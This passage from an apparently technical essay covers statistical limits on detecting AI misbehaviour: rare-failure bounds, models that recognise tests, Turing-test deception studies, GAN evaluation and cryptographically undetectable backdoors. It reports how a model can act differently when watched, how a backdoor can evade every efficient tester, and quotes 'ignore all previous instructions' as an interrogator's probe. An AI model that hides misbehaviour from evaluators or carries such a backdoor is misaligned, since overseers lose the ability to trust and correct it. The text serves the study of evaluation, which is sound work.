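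The rule assumes that the evaluator draws prompts independently from the distribution that matters and recognises every occurrence of the behaviour. If the grader notices only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also limits how often the behaviour occurs, not the share of prompts that can cause it. If the new version misbehaves in only one of ten answers to such prompts, their share could be ten times as large as the bound suggests.

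### When use and testing differ

The discussion so far has assumed that prompts in use resemble test prompts. Srivastava also considers a set of prompts that has a higher probability, d, of coming up in use than in testing. This can happen without any deception. For example, a manufacturer may test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and sell it to someone who drives through snow every day. In the API audits, some endpoints passed on Wikipedia prompts and failed on coding tasks.

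Srivastava measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and writes L for the difference between the average harm on prompts in the set and on all other prompts. The evaluator sends q test prompts to either a safe model or an altered one, then estimates the average harm in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is no smaller than

(d · L / 4) · (1 − e)^q.

The proof treats the estimate as a guess about which model the evaluator has tested:

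1. The true values for the two models differ by at least d·L, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that.
2. If a fair coin picks the model, even the best estimate falls on the wrong side with probability at least ½ · (1 − e)^q.
3. Multiplying the two gives a minimum for the average error over both models, and at least one of them must have an error that large.

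With e = 1/10,000, q = 1,000, d = 10% and L = 1, the altered model causes at least 0.1 more harm on average than the safe one, and the lower bound on the error is about 0.023. If the difference is exactly 0.1, the best possible estimate has an expected error of about 0.048 for whichever model it estimates less accurately, so the bound is correct but loose. The bound shrinks quickly once q is well above 1/e. If e is zero, the bound stays at d·L/4 however many prompts the evaluator sends.

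The bound assumes that the two models agree exactly outside the set, which is unlikely after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues, for example, could often use prompts from Wikipedia to detect that a model had been trained further on code. Small differences on ordinary prompts can add up, as with the two coins, until a tester can tell the models apart even if no prompt falls in the set. But the tester knows only that the models differ, which a developer comparing an old version with an update already expects. The tester learns nothing from these small differences about what happens on the rare prompts.

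Srivastava's extension to partial differences still requires exact agreement outside the set and relaxes only the difference inside it, so it does not help here. Its statement also assumes a difference of at least c, but the proof needs a difference of at most c.

The bound also assumes that the evaluator draws prompts at random, without knowing where the set lies. Srivastava has a second result for evaluators who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Here the set is scattered at random over all possible prompts, so every new prompt falls in it with probability e, however the evaluator chooses. The minimum error is then (e·L/4)(1 − qe). The formula contains e instead of d because, on average, prompts in use fall in a randomly scattered set no more often than test prompts do. For e = 1/10,000, the minimum error is at most 0.000025, which is too small to cause much concern.

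A large gap between testing and use is therefore much harder to maintain when the evaluator can choose the prompts. Srivastava guarantees such a gap by giving whoever triggers the behaviour a cryptographic secret that the evaluator lacks. These are worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that typical trained models behave this way.

### Choosing where to look

Evaluators usually do have some idea where to look. In stratified sampling, they divide the prompts into categories, test each category separately and weight the results by how common each category is in use:

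overall rate = sum over categories of (share of use × rate within the category).

If one prompt in 10,000 reveals a difference and all such prompts belong to a category that makes up 1% of use, the rate within that category is 1 in 100. An evaluator then needs about 300 prompts from the category for a 95% chance of detecting the difference, instead of about 30,000 from general use. This smaller sample is enough only if the evaluator picks the right category, and 300 prompts from one category that show no difference provide no evidence about the other 99% of use. When results from several categories are combined, weighting each category by its share of use corrects for a test suite in which some categories are more common than in use.

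A targeted search changes prompts until one produces the unwanted behaviour. One success proves that the behaviour exists, but a failed search is hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such searches can find behaviour too rare to matter in use. The searches can also miss behaviour by trying the wrong kind of prompt or getting stuck on a poor solution. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one method that searches for prompts often finds none that produce the rarest outputs, and its estimate of their probability is then zero.

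Other methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a rare answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The evaluator draws answers from a less safe model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weights them to correct for the difference. An answer ten times as likely from the less safe model as from the tested one counts for a tenth. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate becomes unstable if the less safe model hardly ever gives some of the harmful answers that the tested model can give, because those answers receive enormous weights when they do appear.

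Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the tested model itself, without a second model, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Many APIs don't let users restart the model from an unfinished answer, which this method requires, or see the model's probabilities, which importance sampling requires.

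### Extrapolating from near misses

A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues use each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour being tested. Measuring p on many prompts shows how close the model came to failing, even if no answer in the test was harmful. A simple count of failures discards this information.

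To forecast the highest p among a much larger number of prompts, they convert each p into a score,

s = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s should fall roughly in a straight line when s is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

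In practice, −log p then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows are test results, and the other three are extrapolated from the line through those two points.

| Share of prompts with at least this p | p |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
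| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have missed this behaviour, although about one prompt in a million produces it at least 6.5% of the time. Risk can also build up across many prompts even if none is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

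Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments they computed the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating p from repeated answers takes a lot of computation. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

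Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high.

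In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

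Extrapolation works only if some test prompts come close to producing the failure. If p is exactly zero outside a small set of prompts, as it can be in Srivastava's example, a test that misses the set provides nothing to extrapolate from. The method therefore suits failures that become gradually more likely across prompts, but not those with a sharp trigger. It also assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use, but users can change what they ask as they adapt to the model. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond the tested range.

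### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations can reduce the mismatch by using them as test prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

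The first comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Where both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them predicted it only 54% of the time. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are evidently a poor guide to how common it will be.

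Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", per 100,000 answers, but the real figure, 35.2, was about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the state of the model's tools. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

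Even a perfect simulation can miss rare misbehaviour if it is too small. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper bound on the rate after 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour. At that rate, a billion answers would include about 30,000 cases.

### When a model can recognise a test

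The methods above assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt in use. If a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, the prompts that reveal the difference may be common in use but never occur in testing. With e = 0 and d = 1, Srivastava's minimum error is L/4, however many prompts are tested.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identification. An "alignment hypothesis" in his framework specifies how a model would behave in every possible interaction, for example because of its goals or constraints. Two such hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable if they lead to the same distribution of everything an evaluator can observe in the test. His theorem makes three assumptions:

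1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. There are two hypotheses that agree on all the interactions in the test and differ elsewhere.

It follows that no test of this kind can identify which hypothesis is true. The proof is short because this result follows almost directly from the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator sees, the evaluator can't tell them apart, whether or not the model recognises tests. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a pair is among real models. Recognition matters because it lets a model behave well throughout a test and badly throughout its use, so more prompts of the same kind don't help.

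Santos-Grueiro illustrates such a difference with simulated agents that cross a grid while avoiding lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Removing the guardrails from a handful of test layouts would have revealed the difference almost at once. The example therefore shows the danger of testing under a single condition, but not that the two agents are impossible to tell apart.

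His other experiment uses a language model, Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so on every new prompt that kept the original wording of the instructions. This proves that a model can learn to switch, but he trained it to do so, so the result is not evidence that other models switch.

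The switch also depended heavily on the wording. With paraphrased instructions, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), down from 100%. When the paraphrase announced an evaluation, the model mostly stopped following the output format, giving no valid label in 982 of 1,440 cases. It answered "refuse" in the other 458 and never answered "comply". These counts don't support Santos-Grueiro's reading of the drop as a sign that the model chose a different policy about 84% of the time.

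### How well models recognise tests

To measure how well a model recognises testing, we can make it the distinguisher in a game where the task is to tell testing from use. If no distinguisher with the model's information has an advantage above α, the rate of any behaviour, such as refusing, differs between testing and use by at most 2α. With a larger difference, a distinguisher could get an advantage above α from the behaviour alone. Santos-Grueiro proves a version of this limit in terms of mutual information.

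*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to advantages of about 0.19 and 0.31. A model that recognises tests this well could behave differently in tests and in real use, with a gap of up to 38 percentage points at the lower AUC and 61 at the higher, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether it does.

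Part of the AUC may come from the choice of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of those from real use, and the rest were mostly coding sessions and other agentic tasks. A rule that called every chat a test would have an AUC of about 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations and could change how the models ranked. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another, lowering its AUC by up to 0.08.

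A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested, or act on it, during the test. The question may also affect the answer, and a model could answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests, so recognition can affect behaviour, at least under such intervention.

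Counting how often models mention being tested does not reliably show whether their internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such mentions with internal activity in six open-weight models. It used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activity that separates "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer of each model, this direction distinguished real chats from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7. Yet a language-model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

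The two measures may disagree because models recognise tests without mentioning them, or because the direction partly tracks the style of benchmark questions rather than the idea of being tested. Heidari and colleagues also artificially pushed the activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side, and report that three then mentioned being tested more often, as expected. In those three, the direction is therefore related to the idea of being tested, but this doesn't establish that it has the same effect in normal operation. Under either explanation, if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test.

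Using real conversations as test prompts removes many of the cues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues report that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in their simulation as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. These similar rates are themselves a low-advantage result on one measure, so a different measure might distinguish the simulation from real use.

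## The Turing test with human interrogators

In the Turing test, the distinguisher is a person who exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a practical replacement for the question of whether machines can think. He started from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, put a machine in the man's place, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar figure of 70% correct identifications after five minutes belongs to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not to this criterion. That figure corresponds to an advantage of 0.20.

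### Three parties and five minutes

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party game with modern language models. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. The interrogator chats with two "witnesses", one human and one AI, on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picks the one they think is human. Because every game has exactly one human witness, an interrogator who guesses is right half the time, even if they tend to assume that strangers are human.

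The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, without learning whether their verdicts were right. The 1,023 games had a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes, so the query budget was very small, although interrogators could base each message on earlier replies.

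Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study before picking this persona and the two models that used it. As a control, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

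The table shows how often interrogators identified the AI as the human. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups (95% interval) | Interrogators' accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% (67–78%) | 27% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% (50–62%) | 44% | 0.06 |
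| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% (30–47%) | 62% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 35% (28–44%) | 65% | 0.15 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% (17–31%) | 77% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 22% (15–30%) | 78% | 0.28 |

Over all 1,023 games, the interrogators were right 53% of the time, an advantage of 0.03. This average doesn't show what people can detect, because it combines systems they usually recognised with one they usually mistook for a human.

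### The sign of the advantage

The interrogators' advantage against GPT-4.5 with the persona was 0.23, almost as large as their 0.27 against ELIZA. They were mostly right about ELIZA but usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. If they had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about half the time. Instead, they noticed something that distinguished it from the person and drew the wrong conclusion.

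An evaluator could use these mistakes to detect the model. Jones and Bergen ran the undergraduate study first. If an evaluator had seen its results and then reversed every verdict the Prolific participants gave on GPT-4.5 with the persona, the reversed verdicts would have been right in 111 of 147 games, or 76%. The interrogators could not have done this themselves, because nobody had told them that they tended to be wrong. Reversing verdicts is also a bad rule in general, since it would have made the verdicts on ELIZA wrong 77% of the time.

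Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at finding the human. This criterion is one-sided, so a model passes whether interrogators choose it as the human half the time or three quarters of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that a higher figure means the experiment went wrong. They are right that a perfect imitation would score 50%, but a higher score doesn't require a faulty experiment. As Jones and Bergen explain, interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that some people would also beat most other people at this game. That is probably true, but a witness who wins 73% of games against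 randomly chosen people is still distinguishable from a randomly chosen person.

### When the win rate is near 50%

Llama-3.1-405B with the persona came closest to a low advantage, with interrogators choosing it as the human 56% of the time. The undergraduates chose it 45% of the time and the Prolific participants 65%, a gap of about three standard errors. If an evaluator had reversed only the Prolific verdicts, 149 of the 247 verdicts would have been right, or 60%. This figure is somewhat too high because it depends on choosing which group to reverse after seeing the results, but it shows how an average near one half can come from groups that make opposite errors.

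The undergraduates' results alone are also weaker evidence than the word "pass" suggests. Their accuracy against this model was 55%, with an interval from about 45% to 64%. ELIZA's poor score shows that the test could detect an advantage of around 0.3, but 108 games are too few to detect one of 0.05 reliably.

A Finnish experiment shows how errors can cancel within a single group. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish text, especially colloquial text. In 36 games, judges picked the human 17 times and the AI 16 times, and 3 games were undecided. The model passed by the criterion fixed in advance. But the interval for the judges' accuracy in the 33 decided games runs from about 35% to 67%, and the experiment had no weak control such as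 ELIZA. If the judges' true accuracy had been 65%, an experiment of this size would have failed to detect it more often than not.

The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question. In 23 cases they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those verdicts were correct, while 15 were wrong and 6 undecided. Someone who had treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases. Questions that probed the known limits of language models led to more right verdicts than wrong ones. So the judges' near-chance result does not mean that the answers lacked usable clues. However, the model had written its own prompt, which included instructions to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. Treating colloquial language as a sign of the machine might therefore fail against a model with different instructions.

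### More time

In their replication, Jones and Bergen raised the limit to 15 minutes and did not let interrogators stop early. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

| AI witness | Chosen as the human (95% interval) | Interrogators' accuracy | Advantage |
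|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 59% (51–67%) | 41% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 56% (48–63%) | 44% | 0.06 |
| ELIZA | 17% (11–26%) | 83% | 0.33 |

The change from 73% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 may be due to the model or the time limit. Llama allows a cleaner comparison, because the model, the persona and the recruitment platform stayed the same. Prolific participants' accuracy against it rose from 35% to 44%, as one would expect with more time, though the rise could also be due to chance. Their advantage fell from 0.15 to 0.06 because their accuracy moved closer to 50%. An evaluator who reported only the advantage would conclude that more time had made people worse at the task, even though their accuracy had risen.

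Rahimov and colleagues describe an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. They attribute this to the longer conversations. But the judges in the Finnish games performed at chance, and those games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The two experiments also used different models, instructions and participants, so conversation length alone can't explain the contrast.

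### Practice, pay and expertise

Practice with feedback helps, at least with written texts. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts and had to say which one an AI had written. They were right 55.4% of the time (95% interval 52.0–58.7%) without feedback and 65.1% of the time (62.4–67.8%) when they received feedback after each attempt. Feedback raised the advantage from about 0.05 to 0.15. Several participants were consistently wrong, all of them in the group without feedback. Presumably they had noticed a real difference between the texts but took it as a sign of the wrong author, a mistake that feedback would have corrected.

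Exposure without correction seems to help less. People in *AI or Human?* (2025) judged whether an AI or a person was operating a robot, and their accuracy stayed at chance across interactions. In Jones and Bergen's studies, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. However, middle-school students in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) improved as they played live group games with a hidden AI. Their odds of voting correctly rose by about a fifth with each further round, and on the second day they used strategies aimed at the AI's limitations more often.

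It is still unclear whether paying people for correct answers improves detection. Rahimov and colleagues report that people detected the AI much better in an "enhanced" test than in a simple one. The enhanced test included a bonus for correct identification and a quiz to exclude inattentive participants, but it also gave people five minutes instead of two and a human to compare the AI with, so the comparison can't isolate the bonus's effect. The simple test also can't measure a distinguishing advantage, because the partner was always an AI.

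Jones and Bergen chose the strongest of several models and prompts, but they did not select their interrogators for skill. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would correct this imbalance by first finding the people who are best at spotting machines and then testing new machines against them. Some tactics may also be worth teaching. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", though the people who thought of this may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

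### Detectors that read the same conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games, using 557 pairs of conversations and leaving out the shortest. The human interrogators had been right on 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right on 89.4%, and the best language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right on 77.9% and 75.9%. The transcripts therefore contained far more evidence than the interrogators had used.

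Giving the witness a persona reduced the accuracy of both people and language models as interrogators. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, and the human interrogators' fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero stayed about as accurate as before. But it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while both language models did so every time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and ELIZA is not a language model.

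The detectors had some advantages that a person in a live chat lacks. The best ones were newer than the witnesses and may have seen text from those models in training. They also read conversations in which human interrogators had already asked the questions. But they could not ask any themselves, so a detector that chose its own questions might do even better.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 39.9% of the pairs in this benchmark, nearly five standard errors below 50%. Its p-value is above 0.999 because Hager and colleagues tested only for scores above chance. Its verdicts still carried information, since reversing them would have given the right answer on about 60% of the pairs.

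### When ordinary people are the right testers

Detectors outperform people, but the human result is more relevant when the concern is that a machine will deceive ordinary people. In that case, ordinary people are the right adversary class. Someone who receives a message from a stranger usually has no trained classifier or list of effective questions, and GPTZero's success on the same transcripts does little to help people who never run it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones as advising people to be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

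The experiment may underestimate the risk of fraud. The interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, and they could compare it with a real person. The target of a fraud has no such warning and often talks to only one party. The sign of the advantage is essential here, because people who choose the machine as the human 73% of the time do worse than people who guess at random.

"Ordinary people" is still too broad a description of the adversary class. The two groups differed by about 20 percentage points on Llama with the persona, perhaps because the undergraduates could ask about campus life and current slang. The results cover short text chats with a stranger, so they do not show how well a model could imitate a particular friend or keep up the deception for weeks. If a messaging service scans conversations automatically, the relevant adversary class includes its detector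 as well as its users.

### From passing to intelligence

People disagree about whether a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent, and Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, tries to sort out the positions. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, frames a version of the argument as a distinguishing game. He counts system A as at least as intelligent as system B if B, acting as the distinguisher, can tell A from another B with probability at most ½ + ε, because A can then do everything B can do, as far as B can judge. He compares this with pseudorandom numbers, which can replace truly random ones in any efficient computation.

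Pseudorandom numbers can safely replace truly random ones because they pass every efficient test, including any efficient computation that uses them. A few hundred people chatting for a few minutes try only a small fraction of the possible tests, and GPTZero can already tell the models from the humans in the same conversations. Interrogators also rarely tested ability in the usual sense, since they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

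Win rates are a poor measure of ability. GPT-4o can do a great deal that ELIZA cannot, but interrogators judged the two to be human about equally often. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 35% to 73% without changing its weights.

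## Distinguishers limited in size or computing power

GPTZero detected evidence in the Turing-test transcripts that the human interrogators had missed, but finding a better tester isn't always possible. Researchers have proved that some pairs of systems differ greatly even though no tester in a large class can tell them apart. One proof covers all neural networks with a limited number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and another covers all programs with a limited running time.

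### Small networks and missing variety

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator takes one image at a time and learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and training uses its outputs to improve the generator. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. GANs were a leading method for generating images in 2017, but other methods have largely replaced them since. Developers still use the idea when they train the distilled students described earlier against a classifier.

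If the discriminator could be any function at all and had unlimited samples, its failure would mean that the generator had learned the distribution of real images. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that this conclusion can fail badly for a discriminator of realistic size. Take any distribution of real images, draw m images from it, and build a second source that shows only those m images, each equally often. If m is at least about

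(p log p)/ε²,

then almost certainly no discriminator with p parameters has average outputs on the two sources that differ by more than ε. In the convention used here, this limits the distinguishing advantage on one image to ε/2. The full formula also contains a constant and a measure of how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the parameters, but this measure matters little because it enters only through a logarithm.

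The argument is easiest to follow for a discriminator whose parameters each take up 32 bits of memory:

1. Consider a single discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average output on m random real images differs from its average on all real images by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²).
2. There are at most 2^(32p) different discriminators of a given design, because p parameters of 32 bits have no more settings than that.
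3. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2^(32p) · 2·exp(−2mε²). This falls below 1 once m exceeds about 11p/ε².
4. At that point at least one set of m images must work against all the discriminators at once, and with slightly more images nearly every set does.

Arora and colleagues allow parameters to take any value in a range. Nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so a fine grid of settings can approximate all of them. The logarithm in the formula comes from the size of this grid.

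With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the simplified version gives about 1.1 billion images. No discriminator of that design then has an advantage above 0.05. An ideal tester would still almost never be wrong, because a new photograph will practically never match one of the 1.1 billion images pixel for pixel, so the total variation distance is close to 1. Training the discriminator on more images doesn't help, because the result holds for every setting of its parameters.

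A larger class of discriminators would detect the missing variety, but a discriminator of unlimited size can also tell apart two finite batches from the same source, just as raw counts of long answers make a language model look different from itself. A small class gives reliable estimates because it ignores most of the detail in a sample. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes this tradeoff and argues that several practical GANs handle it well. For these GANs, a distance of exactly zero implies that the distributions are equal. This is compatible with the result of Arora and colleagues, which concerns distances that are small but not zero.

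### Counting duplicates

The theorem shows that a generator could satisfy a discriminator with limited variety, but not that real generators do. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test to find out. It uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a source produces N images equally often, a sample of s images contains at least one repeat with probability of about

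1 − exp(−s²/(2N)).

As a rule of thumb, if samples of size s often contain a duplicate, the source has about s² different images. If half of all samples of 400 images contain a duplicate, the rule gives 400² = 160,000 images, and the formula gives about 115,000. The source of 1.1 billion images described above would produce a duplicate in about half of all samples of 39,000.

Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They drew a sample, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye. They repeated this with fresh samples to find the sample size at which duplicates appeared at least half the time.

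| Generator | Images | Sample size | Estimated variety (s²) | Images in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | about 400 | 160,000 | over 200,000 |
| ALI | Faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 | over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |

The training images most similar to the duplicates were clearly different from them, so a check for memorised photographs would have missed the problem. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes, the largest about 64 times as big as the smallest. The estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. The result fits the theorem, though they call this a crude first test.

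Duplicates measure the probability that two random images match, which equals 1/N only if all N images are equally likely. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) also points out this assumption of equal likelihood. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a sample of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time despite the generator's enormous variety. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator would be faulty anyway.

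The test also depends on what the person inspecting the pairs counts as a duplicate. The face photographs show about 11,000 people, so 400 random photographs would include about seven pairs of the same person if everyone appeared equally often. Someone who repeats the test should therefore run it on real photographs too. The test does not work on blurry images, and its results for pictures of bedrooms were inconclusive.

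Despite these problems, looking for repeats is a simple way to detect duplication that a trained discriminator can miss. The discriminator judges each image separately, and each duplicate can look realistic. Duplicates show up only when someone compares the images with one another, which is also how repeated answers reveal a watermark with a limited key.

The ALI generator's better score does not come from a guarantee. ALI also trains a network to convert images back into the random numbers that produced them. The original theorem does not seem to cover such designs, but *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that their training can come close to its goal even when the generator produces only a limited set of images.

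Making the discriminator bigger may not solve the problem either. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a certain simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, then for many natural target distributions there are GAN generators of moderate size whose output is far from the target, yet no polynomial-size discriminator can detect the difference. The result covers discriminators whose output does not change too abruptly with the image. These discriminators fail here because the task takes too much computation, and the same obstacle can prevent black-box tests from detecting a hidden mechanism in a model.

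### A backdoor that no efficient tester can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor and sell a service that changes a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank would probably test the model on past applications, but these would not activate the backdoor.

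Their main theorem relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A signature scheme is unforgeable if no efficient program can produce a valid new signature without the secret key. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do. The theorem is:

If unforgeable digital signatures exist, then for any classifier training procedure, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that every efficient tester with black-box access has only a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

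The company picks a single method that defeats every efficient tester, including those that know exactly how it works and choose each query based on earlier answers. Only the key has to stay secret. The advantage is an average over random keys because, for any particular key, there is a short program that already contains an input that activates the backdoor, although nobody without the key has a practical way to find that program.

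"Negligible" keeps its original cryptographic meaning here, unlike in most tests of trained models, because the company can choose a longer key if the model's inputs are long enough.

### How a successful tester would forge a signature

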